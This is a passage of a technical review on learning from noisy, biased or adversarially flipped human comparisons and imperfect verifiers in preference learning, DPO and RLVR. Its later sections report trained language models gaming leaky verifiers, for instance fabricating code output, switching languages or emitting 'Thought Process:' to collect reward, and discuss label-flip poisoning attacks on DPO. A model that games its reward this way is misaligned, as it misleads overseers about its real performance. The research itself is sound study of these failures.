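An exoskeleton program can settle on the wrong step length if it assumes that comfort either rises or falls steadily as steps get longer. In a hypothetical case, a user's comfort falls as step length increases from 8 to 12 centimetres, then rises at the same rate up to 18, so 18 is the best setting and 8 is only the best of the short ones. The program uses Thompson sampling. It draws one of its two hypotheses, goes to the end of the range where that hypothesis predicts the most comfort, and compares the setting there with its neighbor. The user picks the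 more comfortable setting 80% of the time, and the program correctly assumes a 20% error rate.

If the program draws "shorter is better", it compares 8 with 9 centimetres, and the user usually prefers 8. If it draws "longer is better", it compares 18 with 17, and the user usually prefers 18. Each hypothesis therefore leads to questions whose answers tend to support it. The hypothesis that best fits the answers is the one the program has tested more often. By symmetry, half of all sessions end with the program certain that 8 centimetres is best, even though the user made only random errors. A program that compared 8 directly with 18 would have correctly identified 18 as the best length.

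The greedy learner that Slivkins and colleagues studied got stuck because it never explored. This program explores, but no result at the short end can reveal that it is wrong about the shape of the curve. Planning ahead wouldn't necessarily help either, since a learner can only value information about hypotheses it considers possible. Esponda and colleagues' theory covers learners that plan ahead in this way.

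For a user who likes 13 centimetres best, the same program would keep switching between "shorter is better" and "longer is better". Each belief leads it to ask about the end of the range that the belief favours, where the user's answers (9 over 8, or 17 over 18) count against that belief. The program would therefore divide its questions about equally between the two ends.

Esponda and colleagues analyse a similar case. An agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to an event 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, but the agent believes the event is equally likely either way. The action that makes the event likely earns a reward only if the event doesn't happen, and the other earns one only if it does. The more the agent uses either action, the better the other looks. The agent never settles on one, but the share of time it spends on each converges to one half. It comes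 to expect a reward half the time but receives one only a quarter of the time.

In another of their examples, the agent's estimate of an average can end at 0 or at 2/3, depending on which side of 1/3 it starts. An example with three actions has no stable end point, and the agent cycles through the actions for ever. Each cycle takes longer than the last because each new action changes the overall shares less than the one before. An observer who watched for a limited time could easily mistake one stretch of the cycle for a final choice.

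A learner can end at a self-confirming outcome if every belief close to that outcome leads the learner back to the same action. Under this condition, a theorem shows that the learner has a positive chance of ending there from at least one prior that gives every region of hypotheses some probability. The theorem doesn't give the size of that chance or cover every prior. It does show that when the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses, giving every region some probability doesn't guarantee that the learner avoids the outcome.

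### Informative questions for the wrong model

Even without this feedback, a misspecified learner can do worse by choosing informative questions than by choosing questions at random. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows this first with a learner that fits a straight line to a curve.

For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. For a learner that assumes a straight line, the two ends are the most informative points because they fix the slope most precisely. Using those points, it learns y = x, which is right at both ends but too high everywhere between them. A learner that picks points at random ends with y = x − 1/6, which is closer to most of the curve. The first line's average squared error is six times the second's. Choosing the ends would be excellent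 if the relationship were a line.

Sloman and colleagues then turn to preferences. Simulated people decided whether to accept gambles, each with some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. The learner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

where p is the probability of winning, G is the gain and L is the size of the loss. The learner estimated only α, which describes how much less each extra dollar matters. The simulated people actually followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of human behavior, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The learner asked 100 questions from a set of 200 gambles, chosen either at random or by expected information gain. The researchers ran 1,000 such simulations and measured how well the learner predicted responses to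 all 200.

When people followed the learner's formula, both methods ended with nearly the best possible predictions, and information gain got there sooner. When they followed prospect theory, information gain led to systematically worse predictions than choosing questions at random. The gap was generally wider when the learner's formula fitted the person less well. Keswani and colleagues had found that active questions often lost their advantage when the rater followed rules that the learner didn't consider, but here they were worse than random ones.

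Repeatedly offering someone an even chance of winning or losing $10 would expose the learner's mistake. Under the learner's formula, the gain and the loss cancel for every α, so every hypothesis predicts a 50% chance of acceptance. A person with mid-range settings for prospect theory, who weighs losses one and a half times as heavily as gains, accepts about 33% of the time. But because every hypothesis gives the same prediction, the question's expected information gain is exactly zero, and a learner that maximises information gain would never choose it.

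Sloman and colleagues found that the damage was smaller when the learner assumed more noise than there really was. In the gambling experiment, the disadvantage of information gain shrank when the learner assumed that a difference in value affected choices a tenth as much as it really did. In the line-fitting experiments, raising the assumed noise tenfold removed the disadvantage. In a third set of simulations, where the learner classified points, the disadvantage shrank but did not disappear.

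Assuming more noise could have helped by changing which questions the learner chose or how it interpreted the answers. When the researchers repeated the line-fitting experiment with the questions that the less cautious learner had chosen, the improvement was nearly the same, so most of it came from the interpretation of the answers. This limits how much the remedy can help a learner that has to pick an option. The researchers scored predictions by the probability given to what actually happened, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. After many observations at the same points, the assumed noise level barely changes the fitted line, but a learner that assumes more noise is less confident in it. A learner that is less sure of the same wrong ranking still chooses the wrong option, as in the opening case, where assuming an error rate of 40% only lowered the odds for B.

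Sloman and colleagues recommend testing the model first, and suggest adding some exploratory questions that don't depend on it.

### How accurate the model of the rater has to be

No model of human judgment is exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about people's values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give evidence for both answers. Their learner infers what people value by watching them carry out a task instead of asking for comparisons, but it relies on an answer model in much the same way.

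Their worst-case theorem covers any task in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, any model of the person and any set of recorded actions. There is always a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but for whom the learner's estimated values are badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

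The proof constructs this person by changing their behavior only at the exact actions in the record. On a continuous range, those points make up almost none of the person's possible behavior, so the change barely affects the divergence, but they make up all of the learner's data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a rater has only two possible answers and a small divergence keeps the probability of each close to what the model predicts. A small divergence can still reverse a near-tie. If a rater picks A 49% of the time when the model predicts 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but with enough answers the learner will rank B above A. This mistake matters little if A is only slightly better, but it is serious if A is much better and a bias has made the choice look close.

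Their more hopeful theorem limits the average error in the estimated values θ̃:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\times\,(\text{average divergence of the person from the model})$$

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action responds to the values, and the theorem requires c to be above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

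For comparisons under Bradley–Terry, c can be very small. If two options can differ in value by as much as 3, c is at most 0.045 and the limit on the squared error is at least 44 times the divergence. If they can differ by as much as 10, the factor is about 44,000. The theorem also does not rule out the opening case, where the model of the rater has a divergence of 0.38 when A is truly better. Even a factor of 44 then allows a squared error of 17, which is more than enough to reverse the order.

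The experiments were reassuring. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in a random direction, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning the task. In all three cases, the error in the estimated values grew at most in proportion to the divergence. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft on a landing pad, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually replaced a model of near-perfect play with one that imitated these people, the estimate of where the people were trying to land steadily improved.

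Better models gave better estimates in these tests, but that doesn't show that the usual models are good enough. The learner had only one number to infer in each test, and in the test with real people, the models were improved by blending in a copy of those people's own behavior. Someone designing a learner rarely has such a copy, and a learner that has to estimate many features can mistake a bias for a preference in more ways.

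Other mistakes arise when the learner is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they prefer the smaller, more expensive one. In one of the paper's simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a safe route that ended elsewhere, and it learned badly wrong values.

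They also prove that some mistakes of this kind cancel out on average. When the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and each set is equally likely to be the real one while the robot assumes the other, the expected loss is zero. The worst results came when the best option was missing from the person's real choices but present in the robot's assumed ones, and each set also contained options that the other lacked. A comparison avoids much of this problem because the program records which two options it displayed, although it has no record of whether the rater read both replies to the end.

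### Answers that someone has flipped

A person who wants the learner to fail can choose which answers to corrupt. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees the two options and the rater's real answer, and then decides whether to reverse it. The adversary can do this at most C times in T comparisons. The value of each option is a weighted sum of d known features, and the real answers follow a model such as Bradley–Terry. Ignoring logarithms and constants, their algorithm's total regret is at most

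$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{\kappa} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa}$$

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in value into probabilities. The first term is there even without an adversary, and the second is the cost of the flips.

With 10,000 comparisons, five features and values between −1 and 1, κ is 0.105 and a learner can lose at most 40,000. The first term of the bound is about 4,800. If the adversary flips 100 answers, or 1%, the second term is also about 4,800. With 1,000 flips, the second term is about 48,000, which is more than the maximum loss, so the bound gives no guarantee. In general, the bound is useful when the number of flips grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If a fixed share of answers is wrong in a misleading way, the bound grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the learner may keep choosing a worse option forever. In the opening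 case, for example, if an unbiased rater would have picked A 80% of the time, a rater who picks it 40% of the time has the same effect as an adversary who flips 40 answers in every 100.

The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to answers about which it was very uncertain beforehand. A flipped answer does most harm when the learner has little other evidence on the matter. After 100 answers about similar pairs, one more changes the estimate only slightly, but the first answer about an unfamiliar feature can change it a great deal. One way to set such a weight is

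$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{s}\right)$$

where s is the learner's uncertainty about the difference in value and a is a constant. An answer's influence is roughly in proportion to w × s, which this rule keeps at or below a. However the adversary chooses, C flips then have a combined influence of at most aC. The price is that the learner also discounts honest answers to its most informative questions, so a very small a would slow it down.

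Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can do much better in general. An example shows why regret has to grow in proportion to C. If A beats B 60% of the time, an adversary can make the results split evenly by reversing one in six of A's wins, which takes one flip for every ten comparisons. So 100 flips hide the difference for about 1,000 comparisons, during which no learner can do better than guess.

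The adversary's knowledge also matters. For a fixed list of options, Di and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Saha and Gaillard whose regret increases by only about C, not C times the number of options. But they point out that work on this setting assumed the adversary must act before seeing which pair the learner will choose. An adversary working as a rater sees the pair before answering.

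The learner also has to know C, or guess an upper limit for it. A guess of √T, which is 100 flips in 10,000 comparisons, keeps the second term of the bound no larger than the first. The same calculation applies to honest errors that become rarer as raters gain experience. If the chance of a misleading answer at comparison t is 1/√t, the expected total over 10,000 comparisons is about 200, and the bound still grows only as √T. If the chance falls more slowly, as 1/t^(1/4), the total is about 1,300. The average regret still goes to zero eventually, but at 10,000 comparisons the bound is again too large to be useful. If the error rate levels off above zero, the bound no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero, unless the remaining errors are random ones that the answer model already allows for.

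A learner with a fixed file of comparisons can't ask new questions to correct the damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this situation for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. In the paper, an attacker chooses up to K comparisons in the file and reverses them to push the model towards particular behavior.

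Their defense relies on a property of a simplified class of models, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant. Each comparison pushes the weights in some direction during training, and reversing it changes that push by βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses and β is a fixed training setting. The change is the same at every stage of training, so the defender can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which answers are false. One version removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, and a gentler version makes them count less in training.

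The guarantee adds the effect of any surviving flips to the bias from discarding good data. For example, an attacker might be able to flip 100 answers in a file of 10,000 comparisons, where 100 of the comparisons could each shift the training push by 2 and the others by 0.5. Without any defense, the attacker can shift the average push by at most 100 × 2/10,000 = 0.02. Removing the 100 most sensitive comparisons cuts this to about 0.005. But the paper's general limit on the bias from removing them is 0.025, so the total guarantee is 0.030, which is worse than the 0.02 limit without any defense.

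The same is true for any set of numbers, because the limit on the bias already includes everything the attacker could have done to the comparisons that the defense removes. The real bias may be far smaller, for instance if the removed comparisons would have pushed the model in much the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't rank the methods. In their experiments on three public datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the sensitive ones, while reducing their weight kept more of the honest data.

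## Training language models on noisy comparisons and verdicts

Yang and colleagues' defense applies to a fixed dataset of comparisons, but many language models train while answers are still coming in. An exoskeleton program can keep a probability for each of 15 step lengths, but a reward model has billions of adjustable weights. No computer can calculate an exact posterior over all their settings, so the program has to approximate it.

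The language model also learns from the raters only indirectly, by learning to write whatever the reward model scores highly. This makes errors in the scores more harmful than their average size suggests. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero across all responses. But the highest-scoring of 16 responses will, on average, be about 1.25 above the mean in both quality and error, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

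Training also changes which responses the program compares next. This can correct mistakes, because the language model will produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates, and raters will then see them. If the raters share the mistake, however, each round reinforces it. For example, if they favor long responses, the language model will write longer ones, and the program will soon be comparing long responses with even longer ones.

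### An ensemble in place of the posterior

The program that Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed replaces the posterior with an ensemble, a set of 100 small networks that each score the same responses. It works like this:

1. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most likely candidates, so the responses differ.
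2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, all 100 networks predict the probability that the rater will choose one response over the other.
3. The program shows the rater the pair whose 100 predictions have the highest variance.
4. After 64 prompts, the program updates the reward model and the ensemble on the new choices, and then the language model.

If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, although the average prediction is also 50%. The variance is a stand-in for expected information gain that takes little compute. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

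The networks train on the same answers but still disagree, because each is the sum of its own fixed random function and a function that training adjusts. The adjustable part learns to compensate for the random one where there are many answers, so the networks agree there, but where answers are few the random parts keep their outputs different. All 100 networks use the main reward model's representation of the text, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to that model's size. But if that representation doesn't capture some difference between two responses, such as a subtle factual error, none of the 100 networks can detect it.

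The ensemble measures uncertainty about which response raters will choose, not about which response is better. When raters usually prefer the worse response, the networks eventually all predict that choice, and the program stops collecting comparisons of such pairs, as in the earlier example with A and B.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, was a predecessor to this work. According to Asghari and colleagues, it used uncertainty about the answers to choose comparisons, which made the reward model much better. But the language model was never updated, so the answers didn't affect the responses it wrote.

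### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The new program matched the conventional method with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000, but the two differ both in how often they update the language model and in how they pick pairs. Asghari and colleagues tested four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | How the program picks a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original language model | At random |
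| Periodic | A language model retrained every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | A language model updated every 64 choices | At random from 16 responses |
| Online with ensemble | A language model updated every 64 choices | Highest variance among 16 responses |

Comparing the offline and online methods shows the benefit of frequent updates, and comparing the last two methods shows the benefit of using uncertainty. The researchers plot a curve for each method and conclude that both changes bring large gains. The tenfold figure is for the two together, so the ensemble accounts for only part of it. They cite earlier work on active exploration that found gains of two to five times with a narrower range of prompts.

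Frequent updates worked only after a change to the training rule. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. In the new rule, the training signal for a response Y that the program compares with Y′ is

$$P(Y \text{ over } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + c$$

where P is the reward model's prediction and c is a small positive constant. Without c, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. With c = 0.05, the signals are +0.25 and −0.15, so on balance training makes the model slightly more likely to write the responses it has just written. This prevented the decline. Lowering the learning rate only delayed it, and made the results worse.

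For every 64 choices the raters make, the language model trains on the reward model's predictions for 512 ordered pairs of responses, many of which no rater has compared. This helps explain how the program learns so much from each choice, but it also means that one error in the reward model can affect many responses.

The researchers also expect a 1,000-fold gain at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation. They measured each model's win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater prefers its response to the original model's, and fitted the curve

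$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants. By these curves, the offline method would need a billion choices to match the new one at a million. The experiments used at most 200,000 choices, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230-fold.

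All these tests used simulated raters whose choices were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, and the same simulator scored the final results. If the simulator favors long or flattering replies, the experiment counts those replies as better, so the raters' choices could not be systematically wrong. The tests therefore show that the program can handle independent random error of the kind its answer model assumes. Researchers could test it against systematic human error by training it on choices from a deliberately biased simulator and scoring the results with an unbiased one.

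### Right-or-wrong verdicts

On math and programming tasks, a program can often judge a single response by checking the final answer against a key or running the code on tests. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program is called the verifier. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the language model write several responses to the same prompt. It then subtracts the group's average verdict from each response's verdict and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a response gets a positive score only if its verdict is above average.

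Verifiers make mistakes too. A false positive accepts a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors only slow training down or change where it ends. Their answer depends on Youden's J, the share of right responses that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts (the false-positive rate):

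$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, while one that accepts responses at random has J = 0.

Let p be the share of bad responses among those the model writes to a prompt. The average verdict on a right response is higher than on a wrong one by J, which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ(p). In the simplest case, with one kind of right response and one kind of wrong one, the share of bad responses changes as

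$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move in either direction. If J is negative, p rises towards one, so the model gets worse until it is always wrong. By this equation, a verifier with a positive J leads to the same final result as a perfect one and only takes longer. For example, if half the responses are bad and both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5 and training goes at half speed.

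Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming with a language model of three billion parameters. They ran each program through a set of tests, flipped the results at chosen rates, and trained the model for 1,410 steps on about 10,000 problems. The model began by solving 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The results after training are averages over five runs:

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
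|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative, as the equation predicts. The noisier runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have eventually reached the same result.

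False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The researchers link this to how fast the last errors disappear late in training, but their own formulas make that stage faster without false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. The start of training offers a better explanation. For a prompt the model answers correctly 12.8% of the time, the equation gives 52% of full speed with false negatives alone and 23% with false positives alone. Most responses are wrong at that stage, so a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones adds a lot of noise.

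The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation implies. At the start, the push in the wrong direction should be only about a fifteenth as strong as a perfect verifier's push in the right direction. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and marked wrong, so the real J may have been below −0.1.

The theory assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted and every right one the same chance of being rejected. The model must also produce some right responses to begin with, because the equation predicts no change at p = 1. If it is right only 1% of the time and writes eight responses, 92% of groups contain no right response to reinforce. Many training methods also add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Rad and colleagues left out of the experiment. With this penalty,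 their theory predicts that p settles above zero at a level that depends on J, so errors affect the final result as well as the speed of training.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that earlier studies flipped verdicts at random, whereas real verifiers, such as test suites, repeat the same errors from one attempt to the next. A test suite that misses a particular bug will accept every program with that bug.

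In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such errors into a verifier for sums with several decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, their models went from solving about 20% of the sums to about 90%. Moderate rates of random error delayed this progress but had little effect on the final result, as Rad and colleagues would predict. Systematic false negatives usually had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

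False positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at a lower point, and when it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models learned the habits that went with each word, so those that wrote "Certainly" still worked through the problem, while those that wrote "python" produced code and made up its output.

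A simplified example shows why J doesn't capture this. Suppose a model writes made-up code in 5% of its responses, and these are always wrong. In the other 95% it reasons step by step and is right a fifth of the time. The verifier rejects only the wrong step-by-step responses. It therefore accepts all of the right responses and about 6% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.94 and the equation predicts fast learning. But the verifier accepts code every time and step-by-step reasoning only a fifth of the time, so training favors code and accuracy falls towards zero. J never becomes negative, because this verifier never rejects a right response. The equation fails because the verifier's errors depend on how the model writes, which training can change.

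Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends on how common the trigger is at the start and on whether responses containing it are better or worse than average. They measure the second factor as

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger t, and A* is how far above or below its group each response would score with a perfect verifier. If C is negative and the trigger is common, the model collapses. A harmful trigger that is rare at the start tends to disappear before it can spread. If C is positive, accuracy usually stalls, because the verifier ends up accepting nearly every response and the model has nothing left to learn from.

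A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When the researchers halved this range by accepting answers on only one side, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate. The one-sided range probably pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a stall, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step.

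These triggers were artificial, but trained models have also found real ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept responses that began as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the verifier accepted.

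Real false positives don't always teach a model to make more of the errors they reward. Gupta and Joshi report that gaps in one set of programming tests raised training scores by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. The gaps let particular wrong programs pass, but the model didn't learn to produce more of them over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys did more harm when they contained the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

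The evidence on random errors is also mixed. The table shows results from three training experiments, the first on a math benchmark and the other two on the sums described above, all as Gupta and Joshi report them:

| Verifier error | Accuracy with accurate verdicts | Accuracy with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the verdicts on 40% of questions | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 85.6% | 64.3% |
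| Accepts anything containing "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

The first row comes from a Qwen model, which stopped learning at an error rate of 50%, where J is zero. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts, rather than all the verdicts on some questions, lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. So random errors can also do lasting damage, at least within the usual length of training.

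One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a math benchmark even when its rewards were completely random (J = 0), compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data, since the model could reconstruct 55% of the problems from the first part of each, while a Llama model could reconstruct 4%. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so their findings about tolerance to errors may not apply to other models.

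### Correcting verdicts for a known error rate

If the designer knows how often the verifier errs, the program can correct for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate, ρ₁ the false-negative rate and R the verdict, which is 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces R with

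$$\hat R = \frac{R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, exactly as with a perfect verifier. But the correction divides by J, which is small when the verifier is poor, so the corrected values become extreme. If both error rates are 40%, the values are 3 and −2, and chance differences between groups have a large effect on training.

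GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction if applied after it, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes any fixed shift or scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore train on the corrected values without normalizing them.

The forward correction gives accepted responses a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero for right responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the model learns by moving away from wrong responses. This correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁, which the program can estimate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected responses.

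Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction on real errors by a verifier that often rejected correct answers in an unusual format. Compared with training without it, the correction raised four language models' average accuracy on six math benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. In a separate test with artificial errors, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was 20%. Without a correction, accuracy fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6%, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections helped even though the error rate varied between formats. The drop in accuracy without a correction contradicts the claim that errors with a positive J only slow training down.

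Gupta and Joshi report that neither correction has been tested on false positives that the model could learn to trigger. They also report that the forward correction failed when the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

### Correcting comparisons

For comparisons, the simplest correction is the earlier mixture of Bradley–Terry and a constant error rate, which allows for a probability ε that the recorded answer is the reverse of the rater's real choice. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build it into DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, and call the result flipping-aware DPO. They compare it with two earlier corrections, cDPO and rDPO. The table uses their formulas with ε = 0.1 to show how strongly one recorded answer pushes the model towards the recorded choice:

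| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Ordinary DPO pushes the model hardest toward the answers to which it gives the lowest probability, which are often the wrong ones. cDPO subtracts ε, the assumed share of flipped answers, from every push. When ε is 0.1, this stops the model from becoming more than 90% confident. rDPO instead adds a constant to every push, so that right and flipped answers together give the same average push as a clean dataset. For instance, if the model gives the right choice a 99% probability, right answers push it toward that choice by 0.135 nine times in ten and flipped ones push it back by 1.115 one time in ten. The average is 0.01, the same as with clean data.

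Flipping-aware DPO treats an implausible answer as a probable mistake and gives it almost no weight. This protects a model that is mostly right, but if the model has confidently learned something false, the method also gives almost no weight to the answers that could correct it.

Xu and colleagues let ε vary from one comparison to the next. A small model estimates it from the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model rates them. If it estimates that an answer is more likely wrong than right, training pushes the language model towards the response that was not chosen. The program first trains only the language model, then alternates between updating the two models.

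One theorem shows that training ends at the same model as clean data would give if the estimates of ε are right. Another shows that those estimates converge quickly if the language model's preferences are already right. Neither theorem covers the case where both the estimates and the preferences start out wrong, and the answers alone may not be enough to tell which to correct.

The inputs to the error estimate also don't distinguish between the two responses. They include the difference in length, for example, but not whether the rater chose the longer response. The estimate can therefore account for raters making more mistakes when lengths differ, but not for raters who consistently favor long responses. Modeling the noise can also make results worse when errors depend on the content. In some tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, such errors badly hurt a leading noise-robust method for learning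 from comparisons, and a method with no special treatment of noise often did better.

### How much random flipping a model can tolerate

Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flipped answers can reduce a language model's win rate by 30%. Theory gives a more optimistic picture under favorable conditions. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related methods without any correction. In their setting, prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred responses, and training is short, so the model has little time to memorize wrong answers. They prove that the model will order nearly all new pairs correctly, with high probability, if the flip rate is no higher than

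$$\frac{1}{2} - \text{constant} \times \frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where N is the number of comparisons and γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster. The clusters also have to point in sufficiently different directions. Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives an idea of how the limit behaves:

| Clustering | 1,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tight (γ = 2) | 33% | 48% |
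| Loose (γ = 0.5) | 8% | 45% |

When the clusters are well separated and there are enough comparisons, accuracy should stay high until the flip rate gets close to one half, and then fall steeply. When the clusters overlap, the same number of comparisons protects against far fewer errors. This may partly explain why the measured losses are larger than the theory suggests, though ordering pairs correctly is also easier than writing better responses. Im and Li also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on real data with added flips and found that the decline differed between datasets, broadly as their theory predicts.

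Their proof depends on flips that are independent of the content, so it doesn't cover systematic errors, which a larger dataset would only reinforce.

For verdicts, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what the program observes during training is not, in general, enough to detect which wrong responses the verifier accepts, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing right responses. They propose auditing some responses for actual correctness and adding a correction based on the results. This makes accepted errors less likely and right responses more likely, as long as the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards the errors. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the responses was enough to produce both effects.

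## Checking whether the learner has found the right option

A learner can be confident in the wrong option, for instance when raters share a bias that its model of their answers leaves out. Checking its choice requires evidence that the learner hasn't already used.

The chosen option's record is poor evidence that it is the right option, because the learner picked it for having a good record. Suppose 20 equally good gaits are each compared with a default gait five times, and the user picks between them at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 wins all five comparisons is 47%. In new comparisons, that gait would win only half the time.

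### Fresh comparisons in the LineCoSpar study

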